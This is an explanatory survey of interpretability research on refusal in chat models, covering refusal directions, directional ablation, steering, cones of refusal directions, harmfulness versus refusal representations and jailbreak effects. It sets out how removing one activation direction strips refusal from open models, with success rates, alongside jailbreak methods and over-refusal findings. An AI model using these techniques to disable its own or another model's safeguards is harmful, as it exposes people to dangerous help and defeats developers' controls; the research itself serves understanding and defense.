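# Content-agnostic mechanisms behind safety behaviors in language models, and how they can be exploited

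## What it means for a safety behavior to ignore content

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests that could lead to harm, rank a developer's instructions above a stranger's, and keep confidential information private. Each of these safety behaviors depends on computation inside the model, and researchers can now observe and alter part of it. Some of this computation is content-specific judgment, meaning that its outcome depends on what the text means and what would follow from answering it. The model also uses content-agnostic mechanisms, which work the same way whatever the request, secret or instruction is about. Anyone who can reach one of these mechanisms may be able to change the behavior without changing what the model has computed about the content.

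Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Neither word alone marks the request as dangerous, so the model has to infer the danger from the combination. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced this refusal through the model's internal components in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and checked their account by switching some of those components off.

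A refusal in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, had a very different cause. The model normally answers a request for three benefits of yoga by listing things like flexibility and less back pain. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and it refused the same request on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful." The vector, known as the refusal direction, was the difference between the model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and contained nothing about yoga. The model still gave a reason about yoga, so the stated reason for a refusal is poor evidence of its cause.

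The contrast between Gemma and Haiku is not clean, because the researchers set Gemma's switch by hand. In ordinary use, something inside the model sets the switch, and it may respond quite closely to content. Haiku may well have the same kind of switch at the end of its chain of inference. Judgment and switch can be two stages of one process, and most of the work in studying them is distinguishing one from the other.

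### From text to refusal

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs into the tens of thousands in the largest models, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so the vector at any token position is a running total of everything the model has computed there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: what one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some layer actively deletes it. For position *i* and layer *l*, leaving out some technical detail,

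$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a bank of artificial neurons that processes one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, using many attention heads in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the head adds a weighted mixture of the values to the current position's residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two operations are completely separable. A head can in principle find its target by the role a word plays in the prompt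 and then copy whatever word is there.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal begins as a higher score for openings like "I" or "Sorry" than for openings like "Sure" or "Here." In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) subtracted the average score of the complying openings from that of the refusing ones. The sign of the difference matched whether the model refused or complied for 94 to 100 percent of harmful prompts, across three model families.

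A model receives a conversation as one string of tokens. The chat template, a set of fixed tokens, marks who is speaking and where the model's answer should begin. The template tokens between the end of a request and the start of the answer have no content of their own, but the attention heads at those positions can attend to the entire request. Arditi and colleagues therefore examined these positions to see how a model forms its response.

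### What safety training adds

A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant follows harmless instructions and declines harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, human raters or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both stages adjust the pretrained weights, but neither specifies how the model should arrive at a refusal. If a crude internal rule and a careful assessment give the same answers on the training examples, they receive the same reward. So for any given safety behavior, it is an open question which of the two a model has learned.

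*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the historical starting point. It proposes two hypotheses about why safety training fails against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Under *competing objectives*, a model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker writes a prompt in which refusing would score badly on the first two. Under *mismatched generalization*, pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so the model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests encoded in Base64, a standard text encoding, but the more capable GPT-4 could, and it sometimes answered harmful ones. For each of 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety testing, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on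 Claude v1.3. *Jailbroken* concluded that scale alone would fix neither problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Researchers still use these hypotheses; *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets out to test mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually. But both hypotheses concern training data and objectives, and *Jailbroken* could confirm them only indirectly because the leading models were closed. It left open whether the results of safety training have a mechanism that can be found inside the model.

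### Information that is present and information that is used

That later work relies on a few tools, which do not all support the same kind of claim. Two of them only read a model's activations, the internal values it computes for a given input, without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these components features and label each one by looking at the texts on which it is active.

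A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this limitation as a disconnect between the probe and the original model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, discuss an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who examined a model with a hidden bad behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Although the pairs had nothing to do with the trigger, the detector ranked a triggered input above a normal one more than 99 percent of the time. It is excellent at detecting triggered inputs but reveals almost nothing about how the hidden behavior works. Many features from sparse autoencoders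 may also play no causal role or may be artifacts of the method, according to Barez and colleagues.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Steering adds a vector to the activations or subtracts one, as in the yoga experiment. Ablation switches a component off. Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $\hat{r}$ is a unit vector in that direction, the method replaces the activation $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$ and leaves everything at right angles to $\hat{r}$ unchanged. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the behavior moves with them. Attention knockout blocks attention from one group of tokens to another to test whether information has to travel by that path. Any of these methods can test a candidate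 found by a probe or an autoencoder.

Removing a component tests whether a behavior needs it, while adding or patching it in tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior. Liu and colleagues ran both tests on 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Switching the neurons off cut the gap between refusing and complying openings by 64 percent, while switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. Copying the neurons' activity from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.

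Interventions also have limits as evidence. A model may behave the same after an ablation because it has a second route to the same output, and when an ablation does change the behavior, the ablated component may be only one of several that matter. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behavior. They also note that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents it.

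### Three questions for every mechanism

Calling a mechanism content-agnostic means claiming that it responds the same way when the content changes, so testing the claim requires experiments that change the content. Researchers have mostly used such experiments to study three questions.

One way to test whether a mechanism ignores content is to keep the form of a prompt, change what it is about, and see whether the mechanism still works the same way. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing "bleach and ammonia" with "bleach" turns a refusal into an advertisement, so something in that process must depend on content. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023), however, found attention heads in Llama-2 whose attention to a forbidden word depended on neither the word nor its position. It matters which component is being tested, because a model's answer can change with the content even when a particular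 head or direction behaves as before.

*Does it transfer across topics?* To test this, a researcher finds a direction or a set of neurons using one group of requests and tries it on another. Liu and colleagues found the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B with only 16 prompts. Ablating them weakened the model's preference for openings that refuse in every harm category of a separate set of 200 prompts, from chemical weapons to misinformation. Suicide was an exception. When the researchers repeated the search with prompts about suicide, only 66 percent of the neurons were the same, and the most important neuron in the general set did not rank in the top 500. Ablating the general set also moved the model from an unclear answer to a refusal on 7 of 17 suicide prompts. The sample is small, but it suggests that a mechanism that works on most harmful requests may not work on all of them.

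If a safety behavior depends on judging the content of a request, details that don't change the content should neither trigger it nor turn it off. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request they wrapped in a role-play scenario, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same wrapping. The model was responding at least in part to the wrapping, and the protection did not extend to attacks that looked different.

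A mechanism can ignore content in one sense but not another. It might treat all drug-related requests alike but have no effect on requests about fraud. Or it might work on every topic but not respond to irrelevant cues, because its inputs are accurate. There is strong reason to think the behavior as a whole lacks judgment only if the mechanism responds the same way when content is swapped, works across many topics, and also responds to irrelevant inputs.

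### One bell, many detectors

A model needs some route from "this is harmful" to the words of a refusal, and it would be odd if it built a separate one for each kind of harm. Similarly, a building's smoke detectors, heat sensors and alarm handles can all ring the same bell, and the shared bell doesn't show that the detectors are crude. A generic output stage is therefore little evidence that the model ignores content. A generic decision would be more troubling, since it would mean that no component upstream assesses the particular request.

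Claude 3.5 Haiku does seem to have detectors for harmful content. Lindsey and colleagues found many features for specific harms, such as software backdoors, that respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining. These features activate a second group that responds to harmful requests in general, and that group promotes a refusal. The researchers think the model learns about the separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to the general harmful-request features. The several dozen features with the most consistent influence on refusals also cluster weakly by meaning, which does not fit a single yes-or-no switch. The evidence has major limits, though. It comes from a simplified stand-in for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

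The distinction also matters for monitoring, even though the model complies in both cases. An attack that only suppresses refusal leaves the model's internal detection of harm intact, so a separate monitor could in principle still read it. That monitor would have nothing to read if the attack prevented the detection itself.

The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B are the best example so far of how late in a model's processing a content-agnostic mechanism can act. They make up 0.014 percent of the model's MLP neurons and lie in the last fifth of its layers. When Liu and colleagues switched them off and ran 520 harmful prompts, the form of the response changed for 80 percent of the prompts. Most of the changed responses replaced the stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. Only 3 of the 520 responses gave harmful help, all with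 disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses.

One of their results seems to conflict with this. On the 16 prompts they had used to find the neurons, the same ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into what they count as compliance. That check looked only at the first 60 tokens of each answer, and it may have counted warnings as real help, which the larger test kept separate. If so, the two results agree. The larger test deserves more weight either way. A benchmark that searches for stock refusal phrases would also count warnings as compliance, so it would rate the altered model as far less safe than the original, even though only three of its 520 answers were harmful.

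## Refusal as a direction in activation space

In an early experiment, researchers got Llama-2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, to refuse to explain how to make a pie. They wrote 32 instructions that differed only in the object they asked how to make. Half of the objects were harmful, such as a bomb or a virus, and half were harmless, such as a pie or a teddy bear. They ran the model on a harmful instruction and copied some of its activations into a run on a harmless one.

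The effect of the copy depended on the layer and token position. Copying at the object's position in the first layers replaced "pie" with "bomb," and copying at the final position in the last layers replaced the output. Copying at a template token just after the request, in the early and middle layers, made the model refuse while still referring to a pie. It described the pie as harmful or illegal and warned that making one without proper training and equipment could be dangerous.

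The researchers traced most of this signal to six attention heads. When they copied only the output of those heads, the model offered to help with the pie as long as it involved no drugs or underage labor. When they also doubled that output, the model refused outright. It also refused to explain how to make a teddy bear, saying that creating a living being requires careful thought. The model still identified what the user wanted to make, and only its assessment of the harm changed, which suggests that it stores the two separately. The experiment covered one model, one sentence pattern and one kind of harm, so it provides little evidence about other cases. The six heads all wrote similar vectors, and adding the average of those vectors was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie.

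### Finding the direction, removing it and adding it

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a complete circuit of heads and neurons behind refusal, but learned little from the rough outline they found. They then tested whether a single vector could control refusal in general. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of their paper, proposes that many different harmful requests activate a single intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If this is right, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse any request.

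To find the feature, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations. For layer *l* and template position *i*,

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)} \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}.$$

Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to one request and keeps what differs between the two groups. This produces one candidate vector for every layer and template position. The researchers tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it barely changed the model's response to harmless instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing the word "I." The 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues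 found in Qwen3-4B lie in that last fifth, so the two studies probably concern different stages of a refusal.

To remove the direction, they rescaled the vector to length 1 and applied directional ablation. Here the dot product $x \cdot r$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along the rescaled vector $r$:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r.$$

Take an activation with only two dimensions, $x = (5, 2)$, and the direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Then $x \cdot r = 5 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4.6$, so

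$$x' = (5, 2) - 4.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, -1.68).$$

The new activation has no component along $r$, since $2.24 \times 0.6 - 1.68 \times 0.8 = 0$. Suppose that a harmless request produces the activation $(2.3, -1.6)$. Its dot product with $r$ is only 0.1, and ablation moves it slightly, also to $(2.24, -1.68)$. The two activations differed only along $r$, so after the ablation they are identical and later layers process them in the same way. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so after ablation they still contain the rest of what the model has computed about the request.

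Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, so that no part of the model could use it. To add the direction, they used the original vector at its full length and applied it only at the layer it came from.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. Ablation, which removes the refusal direction from a model's activations, reduced refusal in every family. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a typical refusal phrase fell from 95 percent to 1 percent. The share judged safe by a guard model, a separate classifier for harmful text, fell from 97 percent to 15 percent. Adding the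 direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions, such as when Gemma refused to list the benefits of yoga.

The intervention was also fairly precise. The altered models lost less than 1 percent on average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, except TruthfulQA. The altered Llama-3 8B no longer tended to answer with a refusal, but it could still produce the words of one. When the researchers asked it to repeat a sentence declining to give bomb instructions, it did so.

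### What "necessary and sufficient" leaves open

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because ablating it suppresses refusal, and sufficient because adding it induces refusal. Both claims are about averages over a set of prompts, and neither implies that it is the only such direction. Adding a large enough vector might also make a model refuse through a mechanism it never uses without the intervention.

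Results in the same paper show that the direction is not strictly necessary for refusal in some models. On a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B without the direction complied with 62.9 percent when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). With Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it complied with only 4.4 percent, so it could evidently still refuse when instructed to be careful. Qwen models complied about as often with Meta's prompt as with their own, so this effect is not universal.

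Another possibility is that refusal is fragile, and that removing almost anything from a model's activations would damage it. Researchers can test this by removing random directions as a control. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ran this control on Qwen 3, a family of models that reason in writing before they answer. The versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters refused exactly as often after losing up to ten random directions. In the smallest version, with 1.7 billion, the rate of harmful answers rose from 22 to 45 percent. Some of the effect of an ablation in very small models may therefore be general damage.

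Removing a random direction is also a weak control, because it barely changes the activations. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. With 4,096 dimensions, removing one takes away on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.02 percent. A stronger control would remove a direction that the model uses for something else, such as the difference between its average activations on two harmless topics. If the model still refused after that, the evidence for a specific refusal direction would be much stronger.

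How refusals were scored adds more uncertainty. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" anywhere. This method makes errors in both directions. An altered Qwen 72B began one answer by declining and then gave the harmful outline anyway, which counted as a refusal. An altered Llama-3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, which counted as compliance. An altered Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with essentially a bath bomb recipe. The researchers added the guard model's score for this reason. The gap between the two scores shows that at least 14 of the 100 answers from the altered Llama-3 8B contained no refusal phrase but were still scored as safe.

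In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested phrase matching on 401 answers whose labels their human annotators agreed on. Phrase matching gave the same label as the annotators for 90 percent of the answers, and a trained classifier did so for 96.3 percent. An error of 10 percent could not explain a drop from 95 to 1, but it could easily explain a small difference between two methods. Winninger considers measurement the main problem of his study and says that it makes results from different papers extremely hard to compare.

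### Many directions that each work

Averaging may not find the best direction or the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a direction by its effect on behavior. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, favoring vectors that caused refusal when added and prevented it when removed, with little effect on answers to harmless requests.

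They then searched for entire regions of such vectors. Given *N* vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other, they considered every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows, and the general shape is a cone. The coefficients cannot be negative, because a negative one would push the model away from refusing. For each cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions and tested what happened when they removed each one by itself. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension increased, particularly in small models. For Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped off after four.

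These cones rule out a unique refusal direction, but they do not yet show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. If it had several separate mechanisms, it should still refuse after one was removed. But removing a single direction in a cone is often enough to stop refusals, so the directions could all affect the same process.

It may seem that vectors at right angles cannot interfere with each other. Within a single layer, this is true. If $r \cdot v = 0$, removing $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

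$$r \cdot \big(x - (x \cdot v)\,v\big) = r \cdot x.$$

However, the next layer computes its output from the altered activation, and that output may contain less of $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean difference and found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ are independent in this sense if removing one does not change how strongly the other appears at any layer:

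$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v},\, r\big) \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

and the same with $r$ and $v$ exchanged. Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers added a penalty for violating this condition and searched again. They found several directions that nearly satisfied it, and removing any of them prevented more refusals than removing a random vector. Each further direction they found tended to be weaker than the ones before. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects also added up when they removed several at once, which did not happen with mean differences taken from different layers.

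This is the best evidence that refusal depends on more than one mechanism, but the search may have found paths that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly checked this by optimizing prompt text to suppress the first independent direction. They succeeded, so inputs can at least affect it. A limitation that is harder to remove is that the search favored directions that imitate the original mean difference. They trained every direction toward the same target answers, which they had generated by adding or removing that difference.

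### Refusing for other reasons

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as when a text model is asked to transcribe a recording or when a user forgets to attach the article they want summarized. If one feature controlled all refusals, it should control these too. Joad and colleagues collected eleven categories of what they call non-compliance. Six concern safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two cover things the model cannot do or be, and two cover requests that are incomplete or impossible to answer. The last is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request.

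Each category's direction was the mean difference in activations between 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of one category were nearly identical.

| Directions compared in Gemma 2 9B | Cosine |
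|---|---|
| Separate samples from one category | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| General harm and crime | 0.73 |
| General harm and professional advice | 0.51 |
| General harm and requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General harm and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

A mean difference captures everything that separates two sets of prompts, including their topics, so low cosines between directions are not enough to show that a model has different ways of refusing. Joad and colleagues therefore added each direction to the activations of three models and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At high strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. The direction for incomplete requests, however, made Llama-3 8B refuse only about two-thirds of the prompts and had no clear effect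 on Qwen 7B.

Directions look alike when they all make a model refuse everything, so results at lower strengths are more useful for comparing them. In Gemma, some directions needed twice the strength of others to have a similar effect. For six of the eleven directions, the researchers tested a strength at which Gemma refused 65 to 71 percent of harmless prompts. At those strengths, it refused 95 to 100 percent of harmful ones. None of the six made Gemma better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones than the others did, and all of them acted like a single control that made it more likely to refuse.

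The directions did change the reasons that the model gave. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful prompts that it already refused. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited the limits of being an AI in every refusal. With the direction from incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand the question in 76 percent of refusals, even though the question was clear. The link was weaker in the other two models, Llama and Qwen, which often still mentioned safety when steered with the first direction. As in the yoga example, the stated reason depended on the added vector and had little to do with the request.

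Removing directions gave different results. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals in Gemma, refusal of requests about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics fell from 100 percent to zero. On the four categories unrelated to safety, the model still refused 34 to 45 percent of the time. Llama and Qwen mostly refused 30 to 50 percent of the time on those categories, but the prompts were ones that Gemma had refused, so the other two models may not have refused all of them before the ablation. In Gemma, the safety direction contributes to more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety, and the rest depend on something else.

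Most directions that cause refusal when added are not needed for it. In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven category directions prevented at most about 14 percent of refusals on a mixed set of prompts. Removing other directions that the researchers constructed prevented most refusals, so the model does depend on a direction to refuse. Making a model refuse by adding a direction is therefore weak evidence about how it normally refuses.

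Joad and colleagues examined features from sparse autoencoders to explain why such different directions behave alike when added. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused from answered prompts. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of these, depending on the layer. They conclude that refusals share a core of features and that a smaller number of specialized ones determine the style. Ten of the eleven categories drew their harmless prompts from the same pool, which probably inflates the overlap.

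A cleaner test is to have a model refuse harmless requests. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) told models to decline every request and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. They measured how many directions it takes to control these refusals and ordinary safety refusals. One direction was enough for safety refusals, and further directions added little. Several differently constructed directions worked about equally well, which is consistent with the cones. But removing the safety directions hardly affected the instructed refusals, and even five directions designed to control them failed. Llama-3.1 8B kept refusing, and Qwen2.5 3B produced incoherent text.

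The cause of the failure with five directions is unclear. Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from prompts and the other directions from completed answers, and the second method may have been worse. They also tested only two small models. A poor extraction method doesn't explain the failure of the safety direction, because the same direction worked on harmful requests. A model can evidently write a refusal without it, which contradicts the idea that a single feature is behind all refusals.

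Over-refusal also seems to differ from the refusal of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it has its own direction and that its activations spread over more dimensions. Joad and colleagues derived a direction by comparing harmless prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction for harmful requests.

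### When removing one direction is not enough

Winninger found that in some newer models, removing the mean difference no longer had much effect, even on harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful information.

| Model | Unmodified | Mean difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% |
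| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% |

Other methods of finding a single direction also left most refusals in place. Three of them had success rates between 2 and 23 percent in the 8B model. Winninger tried only two of them on the 14B model, where they reached 0 and 6 percent. Removing five directions at once raised the success rate to as much as 73 percent in the 8B model but at most 19 percent in the 14B model. Refusal in the 8B model therefore seems to occupy a subspace of several dimensions, while none of the methods found most of what produces refusal in the 14B model.

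Size alone cannot be the reason, because Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the first-generation Qwen 72B and it then complied with 78 percent of harmful requests. Qwen 3 models are newer and reason at length before answering, which gives them more chances to detect a harmful request. Their training may also have made refusal harder to remove. Another possibility is that the directions were poor, since Winninger describes his way of choosing layers as extremely basic. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one family of reasoning models.

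Other studies also find that some refusal remains after one direction is removed. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found that removing several related directions prevented more refusals than removing one, across all the models tested. The study suggests that refusal occupies a small curved region of activation space instead of a line. Some of the remaining refusal may come from a backup mechanism. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier refusal features. Any method that examines only the features active during a normal refusal would miss this kind of backup.

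Still, the extra directions have less effect than the main one. When Winninger removed only the extra directions, the effect was much smaller. When he added the directions one at a time to Qwen 3 8B, only the main one reliably caused refusal. The second worked on some prompts but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the rest did almost nothing. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) also points out that a representation with several dimensions does not always require several ablations. One was enough in the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

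### What survives of the single direction

In many open chat models, changing activations along one direction is enough to turn refusal on or off for many kinds of harmful requests. Several research groups have reproduced this with different models and different ways of finding the direction. The direction is content-agnostic in the sense that the same vector produces a refusal whether the request is about yoga, voting or a list of verbs.

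Arditi and colleagues found what is better described as a dominant direction for refusing harmful requests than as the single direction behind all refusal, and how dominant it is varies by model. Other directions can also be used to control refusal, and some of them appear to act independently. Refusals for reasons other than harm rely on the dominant direction only partly, or hardly at all when the model is following an instruction to refuse. In the larger Qwen 3 models, removing it has little effect. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the much larger systems that most people use.

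The name "refusal direction" assumes too much about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead, and some of their results suggest this. In four base models, which have only been through pretraining and do not normally refuse anything, harmful prompts already produced much more activity along the direction than harmless ones. Safety training apparently connected an existing direction to refusal rather than creating a new one.

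The edit lowered all 13 models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. When asked why the government lies about alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited one offered possible motives for a cover-up. The original had not refused, so the direction must affect more than refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced this side effect by 40 percent on average with the directions they trained, which suggests that the mean difference mixes refusal with something else.

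The model refuses almost all of the harmful prompts used to compute the mean difference and answers almost all of the harmless ones, so the mean difference cannot separate a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. Separating them requires prompts for which harmfulness does not match refusal, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

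## How a model recognizes harm before it refuses

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) uses models' mistakes to test whether activations represent harm or refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when they removed the template tokens that follow a request. This is only a hint that the model forms its refusal at those tokens, because it may also stop acting as an assistant when its usual template is missing. They then compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template after it. A model can attend to the whole request from either position.

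Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions, without jailbreaks, into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used the first two groups as reference clusters and checked which cluster the other two groups, the model's mistakes, were closer to. At the end of the request, the mistakes grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model answered was still closer to the other harmful requests. At the end of the template, the mistakes grouped by what the model did, and the same request was closer to the harmless ones. The result for harm is quite narrow, since the researchers also looked at neighboring positions and found this pattern only at the last token of the request.

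The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests at that token:

$$h = \bar{x}^{\,\text{end of request}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}^{\,\text{end of request}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This method is nearly the same as the one Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction, but it uses activations from a different token position. Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama-2. That alone is weak evidence that the directions represent different things, because a model may represent the same thing differently at different positions. Adding either direction also made the models refuse harmless instructions, so an ordinary steering experiment could not distinguish them.

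### Asking the model about harm

The researchers needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. They put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They call this the reply inversion task. A model that represents the request as harmful should now give the agreeable answer. The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a cake and a bomb:

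| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer both ways. The most natural explanation is that it changes the estimate of the request's harmfulness that later layers use. Adding it produced "Certainly," which rules out its being just another refusal direction. It also produced refusals in ordinary conversations, so it doesn't simply make the model agreeable.

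The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding this direction leaves the model's judgment of harm mostly unchanged, because the answer about the cake stayed "No." But it also changed the answer about the bomb to "No," so it seems to push the model toward negative words in general. The model might therefore have answered "No" about the cake even if the direction had made the cake seem harmful.

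A reader of the researchers' summary raised the related problem that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may simply elicit the words models use to refuse. Without the two fixed answers, they expect the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No." The task is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects more than refusal, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction has nothing to do with harm.

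### What a jailbreak leaves behind

Zhao and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks suppress a model's recognition of harm or only its refusal. They used adversarial suffixes (strings of text that an algorithm optimizes), persuasion and prompt templates, and scored each prompt at each position by which cluster it was closer to. The refusal score was low for jailbreak prompts overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some of them. Those prompts made the model comply even though it still represented the request as harmful.

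This does not hold for all jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties the two directions together, reports that attacks can also suppress the harmfulness direction.

Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its representation of harm. Removing the refusal direction also seems to leave that representation intact. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless instructions with a single direction in each of 12 small models, including base models and "abliterated" models, which had been edited to remove refusal. Finding a direction took only 100 labeled examples each of harmful and harmless instructions.

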